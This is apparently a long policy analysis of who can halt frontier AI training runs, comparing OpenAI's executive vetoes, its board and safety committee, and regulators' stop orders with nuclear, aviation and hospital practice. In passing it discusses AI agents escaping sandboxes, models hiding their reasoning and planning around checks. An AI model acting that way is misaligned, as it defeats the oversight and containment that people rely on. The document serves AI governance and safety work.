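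In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey sent its signal, but both circuit breakers stuck, and an operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later. Investigators then found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment.

The Salem operators had clear instructions for a failed reactor trip, but when OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, its staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. Salem also shows that a successful manual stop can hide a broken automatic one. After any halt, a developer should check which safeguard stopped the run and whether the others would have worked.

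The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by asking plants to describe how they analysed unplanned shutdowns and decided whether a restart was safe. Each plant had to say who had the authority to decide, what criteria they used, and when they needed an independent assessment. OpenAI could publish similar rules for ending a veto without revealing anything about its models.

### Stopping the line at Toyota and Virginia Mason

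Workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull an andon cord when they see a fault. This alerts a team leader, who has until the car reaches the end of that workstation to solve the problem. The line stops only if the leader can't solve it in time, so a mistaken pull usually causes little disruption.

Virginia Mason, a hospital in Seattle, adapted the idea in 2002. Staff who see something likely to harm a patient must report it immediately and stop any activity that could cause further harm. Alerts rose from a handful to hundreds a month by the end of the decade, and the hospital reported lower liability costs.

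Alerts can increase without any increase in danger. If hospital staff notice 1,000 hazards a month and start reporting 30% of them instead of 1%, alerts rise from 10 to 300 though the hospital is no more dangerous. Falling liability costs are also hard to interpret, because insurance prices depend on the wider market and claims can take years to arrive.

A comparison of the years before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of the alert system, because the hospital was also changing in other ways. In November 2004, a patient named Mary McClinton died after staff injected her with an antiseptic instead of a contrast dye. Both were clear liquids in unlabelled containers, so the staff had no visible reason to stop. The hospital disclosed the mistake and made patient safety its overriding goal.

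*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes a larger project in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff followed five precautions when inserting a catheter into a large vein, and if a doctor skipped one, a nurse could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. Average infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. Infections also fell when English hospitals tried a similar programme in stages, but units that joined later already had lower rates before they started, which suggests that much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

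These hospital programmes are better evidence that junior staff will use a stop power than that the power saves lives. The Michigan nurses were also checking a list of five precautions, which is much easier than judging whether a new model is deceiving its testers.

### Why people don't use the power they have

*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), describes the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and two pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone could have used without permission or expertise. When everyone has the power to stop something, each person may assume it is someone else's job, which is an argument for also naming one person who must act.

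Many employees have kept quiet about a problem at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 had at least once felt unable to raise a problem with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively. The study was small and covered all kinds of problems, so it doesn't show how often employees withhold safety warnings.

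For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline. Crew members had spoken up in only about half of the situations they recalled where safety was at stake. Captains, who had the most authority on board, sometimes kept quiet to preserve a good atmosphere. An executive who works with the same two colleagues every week might do the same. The figures rely on memory, and staff may remember an awkward silence better than a routine warning.

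Accident records avoid the problem of memory, but they leave out the accidents that someone prevented. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew errors and found that crew members had failed to monitor or challenge one another adequately in 31. Because the review covered only accidents, it doesn't show how often challenges work.

Two hospital experiments tested whether nurses would obey an order to give an overdose. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Of 22 nurses, 21 were ready to give it before the researchers intervened. Rank and Jacobson repeated the test in 1977 with a drug that nurses knew, and let them consult other people. Only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. The second experiment changed several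 conditions at once, so it can't show which mattered most, but it suggests that knowledge and a colleague to talk to can make refusal much easier. A head of safety would benefit from both, though OpenAI limits whom its outside assessors can talk to.

### A named person and a tested stop

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, try to turn this kind of experience into a public test for AI developers. They define the person in control as someone who can notice serious trouble, contest a decision, halt the system and undo the result, and who stands to lose something by doing nothing.

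They want each developer to say who can stop a system. An acceptable answer must name that person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that outsiders can measure. It must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

OpenAI's guidelines would not pass. They assign the vetoes to job titles, and OpenAI has not published how many safety cases reviewers challenged or changed. Control Room's reported 35-second halt concerns only the machinery. No outsider has seen a reviewer refuse a run and the refusal hold. OpenAI could have an outside assessor observe this on a small run at little cost.

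Penalizing the veto holder for incidents that follow an approval would also help, up to a point. In the earlier example, a reviewer who cared only about keeping the job would veto a run only if the chance of an incident was at least two in three. If every incident that followed an approval led to the reviewer's dismissal, the threshold would fall to one in five. That is a large improvement, but the reviewer would still approve a run with a one in ten chance of an incident.

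Too much personal risk can also make decision-makers avoid hard cases, which Rosenbacke and colleagues compare to a surgeon keeping his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not on how the decision turned out. They also propose a record that names anyone who overrides a warning. Such a record would have exposed Mulloy's waivers and Reinartz's decision not to alert his superiors.

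The paper also applies its questions to fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to a Talmudic rule that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted guilty. Almost all began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for others, which is encouraging for a company that wants to act alone. But the authors chose the examples themselves and say they are illustrations, not evidence that the mechanisms work or would transfer to AI. Such a list would probably leave out rules that one party adopted and soon abandoned. Three of the authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

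They add that a count of stops can mislead, because frequent stops may mean either careful supervision or poor earlier work. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative. An AI developer could publish that number even in a year with no vetoes.

### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's safety reports, thinks AI laboratories should learn from airports and nuclear plants. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box, a mistake that other safeguards catch before it causes a disaster. He says AI developers lack that kind of protection and that governments could require it.

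He also argued in his essay that losing control of AI would do far more harm than a nuclear meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. OpenAI responded that it is expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*.

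A pause helps with a known problem, but Robinson wants protection against mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. His argument is also a reason for a company not to expect too much from a veto. If a run is safe only when an executive reads the evidence correctly, that executive is in the same position as a mechanic whose work nobody checks.

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. A reactor's sensors, operators and containment building work in very different ways, while three executives who read the same safety case are more likely to fail for the same reason. A developer would therefore gain more from adding a reliable automatic stop than from adding another executive.

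Redundancy may also be harder to achieve against a capable model. A model that has escaped one barrier may use the same skill to find a weakness in the next, which a leaking pipe cannot do. Robinson worries that models could become better at escaping a sandbox than people are at keeping them in, so he also calls for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

### Where a training run differs

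Reactor designers can list most of the ways a plant might overheat and set a limit for each. AI developers are still discovering how their models fail, and OpenAI's tests missed some of its most serious failures. Rules like the 1983 restart criteria would therefore cover less of the danger in a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an AI system may be able to read a check and plan around it.

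| Work | Who can stop it | How often it stops | What remains after a stop | Who decides on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor | Automatic system or licensed operator | Rarely; unplanned trips average less than one per reactor a year | Hot fuel that needs cooling | Plant managers, after a review |
| Offshore drilling, since 2013 | Any worker | Varies by site | A well that may still be under pressure | Person with ultimate work authority |
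| Toyota assembly line | Any worker, if the team leader can't fix the fault in time | Often | Unfinished cars | Team leader |
| Frontier RL run at OpenAI | Each of three executives, or the alert system | No published veto; several company pauses in 2026 | Saved copies, and programs or data outside the run | Not specified for a veto |

Systems also differ in how safe they are after a stop. A reactor still produces about 6 or 7% of its full heat just after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami disabled their cooling and three of them melted down. A halted training run is simpler, because saved parameters do nothing by themselves. But unlike engineers, who know where a reactor's fuel is, a developer may not know where an agent has sent its work. Perez groups stops into four types, from an escalator's single button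 to stops for AI agents whose activity may continue elsewhere after a halt at one point.

He also had two language models code about 1,400 reports of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody had stopped the system. Where stopping an AI agent had been possible in principle, the usual obstacle was a lack of technical means. That supports building those means before arguing about who may use them. The 80% figure doesn't show how often stops fail, though, because a system that someone halts in time may never cause a reportable incident.

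Long accident records help other industries set their limits. Frontier AI developers have much shorter records, and each new model differs from the last. A company with 20 training runs and no serious incident could be 95% confident only that its incident rate is below about 14% per run, assuming the next run resembles the previous 20. A veto holder therefore has to rely more on judgement than a reactor operator does, and has less chance to find out whether that judgement is sound.

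The people who stop work most often are usually close to it and can stop it with little disruption. Toyota workers pull the cord often, and their colleagues see that nothing bad happens to them. OpenAI's veto holders are senior executives who review only a few large runs, and a refusal could delay months of work. The reporting line mattered for bank risk officers, and it probably matters more for someone who may use a veto once in several years. A company could make refusals more familiar by letting reviewers halt small runs for a day or two. The training team could continue once it had answered the reviewers' questions.

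## How an executive's veto compares with a board's power

Each of OpenAI's three reviewers can stop a run, but none of them can replace a chief executive who ignores the veto or write the veto into a policy that will outlast them. A board of directors can do both, but directors seldom know enough about a run to judge it themselves.

### What directors can do and what they know

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and under Delaware law the board directs a company's business. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and it can change any internal rule, including one about vetoes. Directors can demand company records that they need for their work, and they can commit the company to contracts that will still bind it under future boards. A head of safety who wanted an outside audit of the sandbox might have to ask a manager for the money, whereas the board could order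 one.

OpenAI has had two boards since its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that trains the models. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. According to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan, other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. On a nine-member board, investors could remove three directors a year, and the Foundation would choose their successors. Investors couldn't take over the board this way, but they could punish directors who had halted a profitable run.

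Directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If a committee meets once a month, the next meeting is on average about two weeks away when a problem arises. Directors can meet within hours in an emergency, but only if somebody tells them about it.

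### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024 to advise it. OpenAI (2024) named Altman one of the four original members and said the company had recently begun training its next frontier model. The committee therefore had no say in whether that run should start.

In September 2024 OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee became an oversight committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) says that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns. The committee reviewed the tests of the o1 model that month. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) again described the committee's authority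 as a power to delay releases.

The restructuring turned this arrangement into a commitment to two states. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan only after the company accepted conditions. Under its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the SSC remains a committee of the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the company. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. OpenAI also agreed to a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

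On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must warn California before it materially changes the SSC's authority, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

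Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive. But if executives don't tell the board about an alert like the one on June 27, Kolter won't hear of it either.

In November 2025 the SSC had four members, three of whom also sat on the company's board, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* The OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. If the other members have stayed, three of the five still have duties to both the Foundation and the company.

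Christiano's arrival may also settle a complaint about OpenAI's promise that, within a year, a second Foundation director would stay off the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out in September that OpenAI hadn't named one. Christiano meets Delaware's version of the promise. California's version refers to a "current" director in October 2025, and he wasn't a director then, but it would be odd for the state to object to a newcomer with his experience.

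Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. But the California memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is needed, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could use this clause to get the SSC a few engineers of its own.

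The Foundation's financial stake may make it less cautious. The stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this rewards speed. The memorandum forbids SSC members to take such financial interests into account, but that rule is hard to enforce because it concerns motives.

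Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since appeared in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, where Kolter testified that the SSC had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He also said that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that the company had not resisted. No executive's veto has as good a public record, but Kolter's account doesn't show how long the delays lasted or whether they changed anything important.

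### Whether the committee could stop a training run

Kolter's examples all concern releases. But under the memorandum, the SSC also oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development includes training. Its power to require safety measures isn't limited to finished models. If the SSC can demand a stronger sandbox, it could presumably insist that a run wait until the sandbox is ready.

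There are two reasons to doubt that the committee could order a halt to training. The memorandum describes halting a release as the most drastic measure, which would be strange if the committee could also stop training. It also ties the approval right to the practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI's public descriptions of that practice concern releases. The contract and a board resolution from September 2024 might settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither.

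The most defensible reading is that the SSC oversees training and can require safeguards for it, but has explicit power to halt only releases. If the company continued a run against the SSC's wishes, the Foundation could replace the company's directors, but the run might finish first. OpenAI's November 2026 post on safety reviews did not clarify whether the SSC can halt training. Adding one sentence to the contract would be enough to extend the explicit power to training.

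The SSC's part in clearing GPT-6 Astra is also unclear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reported that "we" believed the safeguards were sufficient and had restarted the large RL run. Neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions the committee. It may well have reviewed the release, since the Preparedness Framework gives it oversight of such decisions. Its judgement should have mattered more than usual, because Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level. But the posts don't show whether the committee questioned Altman at length or only received a slide deck.

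### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave a similar role to people outside its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some directors. Anthropic designed the number of seats the Trust controls to grow in stages to a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 for a government job.

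The trustees cannot order a run to stop. They would have to persuade the directors they elected, who would then need enough votes to instruct the chief executive. Those directors owe their duties to the company and its public purpose, so the trustees cannot tell them how to vote. The trustees could replace directors who refused, but the decision would probably have to be made before they could find and elect new ones.

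Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Trust hears about high-risk cases, which gives it a chance to object early. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic intended this as a safeguard in case the arrangement worked badly, but investors united against the trustees could also use it to override them. The Trust is therefore better suited to choosing directors who would respect a veto than to exercising a veto itself.

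### What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The attempt to use the nonprofit's power also prompted the company to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with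 Microsoft*.

One of the four was Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, whose former post now comes with a veto. Three days after the dismissal, he signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the decision. Even with a board seat, a senior job and a strong reputation as a researcher, he couldn't stand by the decision for a week.

But the episode doesn't show that staff would rebel against a safety decision. A law firm's review later found that the board had acted within its discretion, and that it dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety. The directors also explained very little, which made it hard for employees to take their side. Employees have much less to accept when one run is stopped than when the chief executive is replaced. Everyone keeps their job, and many of the 394 employees who signed the petition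 on pacing might welcome the delay. So if the chief executive accepts a veto, it may stand in circumstances where a dismissal would be reversed.

If the board can dismiss the executive, his veto depends on the board. But he and any directors who remember OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 will know that removing him could harm the company.

### What the law expects of directors

Delaware directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. Courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. A board that read a head of safety's objections, questioned both sides and let the run continue would probably be safe from liability even if the run went badly.

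A board that never asked about a training run's risks would be in more legal danger. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have recognised that directors have a duty of oversight. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Two years later a lower court allowed a similar case over the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

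Containment is roughly as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's directors could hardly claim they didn't know that agents might escape. Still, lawsuits accusing directors of poor oversight usually fail, because plaintiffs must show bad faith rather than poor judgement, and courts are more willing to punish directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking business risks. A model that learns to hide its reasoning may be more dangerous than a break-in at another company, but it isn't illegal, whereas the break-in probably is.

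In 2023, a Delaware court held in a case about McDonald's that officers, like directors, have oversight duties, including a duty to report warning signs in their own area. If a head of safety counts as an officer, she may be legally required to tell her superiors about a serious danger whether or not she vetoes the run.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more latitude. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. The law protects them if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. They could therefore stop an expensive run to protect people outside the company, or let it continue. Those people cannot sue over how the directors balanced these interests, but shareholders can if they own at least 2% of the company, which at OpenAI's valuation during the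 restructuring meant about $10 billion of shares. Once a company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough.

OpenAI's directors have less latitude on safety because they may consider only the mission. They couldn't lawfully override a veto to protect the share price. They could argue that falling behind a less careful rival would be bad for humanity. Anthropic made much the same argument for dropping its pledge to pause. The rule applies to the board and the SSC, but its wording does not mention a chief executive who overrides a veto without consulting either.

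If directors break the rule, the attorneys general can intervene through their authority over the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain, they could do so if the SSC, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release.

### Whether a board could promise never to override a veto

A board could adopt such a promise as a policy, and a later board could repeal it just as easily. Making it binding is harder because Delaware courts have long been suspicious of agreements that stop directors from using their own judgement on important matters. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court struck down a takeover defence at the software company Quickturn because it would have limited a newly elected board's powers for six months. The courts could well strike down a contract that gave one employee the final decision on every training run, regardless of what the board later learned.

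The company could instead put the veto in its certificate of incorporation, since Delaware law lets that document assign some of the board's powers to other people. Removing the veto would then require a vote by shareholders as well as directors. The veto holder would take on a director's legal duties when using the power, which might discourage some candidates.

A contract with the Foundation may be easier. In 2024 Delaware changed its law so that a company can promise a shareholder not to take certain actions without somebody's consent. The Foundation is a shareholder, and it already has a contract giving the SSC its approval right. The Foundation and the company could add a clause that stops any run from continuing over a reviewer's veto unless the SSC agrees in writing. Directors would still have their ordinary duties, but a chief executive could no longer cancel a veto alone.

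This would be better than an absolute promise. A reviewer might veto a run out of spite or under a secret arrangement with a competitor, and somebody has to be able to deal with that.

### How each power can support the other

| | Executive's veto at OpenAI | Board or SSC |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can act the same day | Can call an urgent meeting, but usually relies on scheduled briefings |
| Knowledge | Reads the safety case and can question the people who ran the tests | Depends largely on executives; no known technical staff of its own |
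| Independence | Works under the chief executive | Can replace the chief executive, but most SSC members in 2025 also sat on the company's board |
| Finality | Unclear, because the guidelines have no rule on overrides | Final within the company in law, but staff and investors can resist |
| Exposure to dismissal | High, with no published protection | Lower; investors can remove up to a third of the company's directors a year, but none of the Foundation's |

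An appeal to the SSC could correct some false stops. In the earlier example, three independent vetoes stopped 93.6% of dangerous runs and 27.1% of safe ones. Suppose the SSC reviewed every veto and released half of the safe runs but a tenth of the dangerous ones. The company would then stop 84% of dangerous runs and 14% of safe ones. If the committee couldn't tell safe runs from dangerous ones and released half of each, the company would still stop 14% of safe runs but only 47% of dangerous ones. That is worse on both counts than letting one reviewer decide alone. An appeal therefore needs directors who understand the evidence, or staff who can explain it to them.

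Veto holders could supply some of that knowledge. The SSC can already read safety cases, but it would learn more from reading a reviewer's written objection and talking to the reviewer without the training team present. It should also hear about objections that a reviewer raised and then dropped, since someone may have pressured the reviewer to drop them.

In return, the committee could protect the person who objects, as a bank's board protects a chief risk officer who reports to it directly. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, the three researchers addressed their open letter to the SSC, among others, because it had "oversight responsibility for safety", as Korbak and colleagues put it. If dismissing a veto holder required the SSC's consent, the committee would be involved while the person still had the veto.

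## How an executive's veto compares with a regulator's stop order

Executives and directors can stop runs only at their own company. A regulator could issue a stop order, a legally binding instruction to halt an activity, to any company the law covers. Drug regulators have long had this power over experiments, so their rules are a good guide to what a stop order for training runs would need.

### How a clinical hold works

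In the United States, a company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial plan, its laboratory and animal results, and details of the doctors involved. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives these, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The agency can also impose a hold during the trial. During a hold, the company may not give the drug to new patients, and existing patients should stop taking it unless the FDA decides that stopping would be less safe.

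The FDA can impose a hold only on certain grounds. For a first trial in people, the main ones are that patients would face an unreasonable and significant risk, that the doctors are unqualified, that the information given to the doctors is misleading, or that the company hasn't provided enough information to judge the risk. On the last ground, the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. Thiokol's engineers, who ended up trying to prove that *Challenger*'s joint would fail, would have been in a much stronger position under such a rule.

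Before imposing a hold on a trial, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the company, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. An official can impose the hold by telephone, but the FDA must explain it in writing within 30 days. The company then submits its corrections, and the FDA has 30 days to reply. The hold stays in place until the FDA lifts it, even if the company appeals to more senior officials. A company that ignores a hold can lose permission to test the drug and face prosecution.

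A regulator can still wrongly approve a restart. In July 2016 the FDA halted a trial of JCAR015, Juno Therapeutics' leukaemia treatment, after patients died of swelling in the brain. Juno blamed a chemotherapy drug it had recently added and offered to remove it. The FDA lifted the hold within a week, but two more patients died of the same complication that autumn, and Juno later abandoned the treatment. A regulator that relied on a developer's account of why a model had escaped could make the same mistake.

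### What the European Union can order

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents a company provides are not enough to determine whether it complies, or if the office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code.

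Article 93 lets the Commission request that the company comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, refusing one can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

These powers mostly begin when a model reaches the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before then, and Article 93 doesn't mention halting training. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach would probably have been outside these powers, since OpenAI never meant to release it.

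A new RL run on a model already on sale in Europe is a harder case. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's later training of a model as part of the same model's life cycle, so the Commission could argue that it may demand safeguards for the new run, such as a stronger sandbox. A company would reply that the run is part of developing a product it hasn't yet released. Even if the Commission won, it could set conditions for the run but could stop it only indirectly.

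### What American states can do

No federal law authorizes an agency to pause a training run. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national security, to require developers to report their largest runs. The order did not provide for stopping them, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

California's SB 53 gives the state information about models before release. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the Act doesn't let the office halt a training run based on these reports. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation,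 which is too little to deter a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $770 million every two weeks. A two-week halt that cost it 1% of that would cost more than seven times the maximum penalty for a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing, but not training, models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

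Illinois's SB 315 contains a stop order only if it lets an official or a court forbid a training run. Duties to publish, report or undergo an audit can expose a dangerous run, but they do not by themselves let the state forbid it.

States can also use older laws. California's attorney general can ask a court to forbid an unlawful business practice, and might argue that a developer commits one by breaking its own safety framework. If the court agreed, it could order the company to follow the framework. This would take a lawsuit, and a judge might decide that the legislature meant SB 53's penalties to be enough.

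### Florida's request for a court order

On September 28, 2026, the day OpenAI published its guidelines, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing AI models without independent safeguards and approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the motion names five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. It is part of a lawsuit Uthmeier filed in June, after the state reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University.

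The lawsuit is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. The other orders Uthmeier wants, listed in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), would keep ChatGPT from minors and restrict features that prolong conversations. The request about development is much broader because it covers "any" model, so OpenAI would need an outsider's approval even for a small and harmless one.

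Uthmeier's motion relies heavily on OpenAI's own warnings. It cites Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. It also quotes Paul Christiano, who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, as seeing "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that Uthmeier called it a rare injunction request that the defendants had publicly endorsed. That overstates the endorsement, because Altman had called for the whole industry to slow down, and an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue. OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for all developers.

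The motion also has legal problems. It relies on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, under which injunctions are "effective throughout the state". Tom's Hardware doubts that such an order could govern model development elsewhere. The judge would also have to connect a training run, which the public doesn't see, to a law about how businesses treat people.

OpenAI had tried to move the lawsuit to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* explains that a state judge would decide on the injunction. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, three days after Uthmeier filed the motion. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction as a request and mentioned no ruling.

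### When a published veto becomes a legal duty

A regulator that cannot issue a stop order might still be able to enforce a company's veto. The most direct way is to seek a penalty under SB 53 when the company overrides the veto, which would be possible if the company had included the veto in its published safety framework.

Companies can avoid this by putting the veto in a different document. When OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the document focuses on specific regulatory obligations, while the older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, treats this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Separate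 documents can be justified, since a company may be more willing to try an ambitious internal rule if failure won't lead to a penalty, but outsiders can't enforce that rule.

A clause such as "Senior leaders may veto a run" gives the state little to check, because it leaves out what happens after a veto. A better clause would bar the run from continuing while a veto stands, name the only body that can lift the veto, and require a dated record of each decision.

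SB 53 may also apply to vetoes described outside the framework. It forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If OpenAI publicly claimed that each of three executives could stop a run, but Altman had privately told them he would overrule any veto, the state could argue that the claim was misleading. The state would need evidence of what happened inside the company, which a reviewer protected by whistleblower law might provide.

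Under similar federal rules, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a claim that would probably mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It would have trouble showing that people choose a chatbot because of who can veto its training, though this might be easier to show for business customers who ask about safety. The commission's settlements often last 20 years, so a settlement could turn a company's promise to respect vetoes into a long-term obligation.

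Investors are another possible audience. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Listed companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over vague boasts such as "safety comes first", but a specific statement that a named officer can stop any run is easier to prove false.

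Rules against deception have a large gap, because a company can openly withdraw its promise without breaking them. They also discourage precise promises, since a developer that promises nothing can't break its word. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by requiring every frontier developer to give someone a veto and forbidding executives to override it.

American research rules already include something similar to an executive's veto. An ethics committee must approve a drug trial, and federal rules forbid hospital officials to approve one that the committee has refused. The committee decides by majority, so its members don't have individual vetoes, but the law protects its refusal without requiring a government official to judge every experiment.

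A company under investigation by the European Commission can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. A developer accused of weak safeguards could offer to give its head of safety a veto that the chief executive cannot cancel. The Commission would still have jurisdiction only if a model were on the market.

### Voluntary standards

The day after Uthmeier filed his motion, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight.

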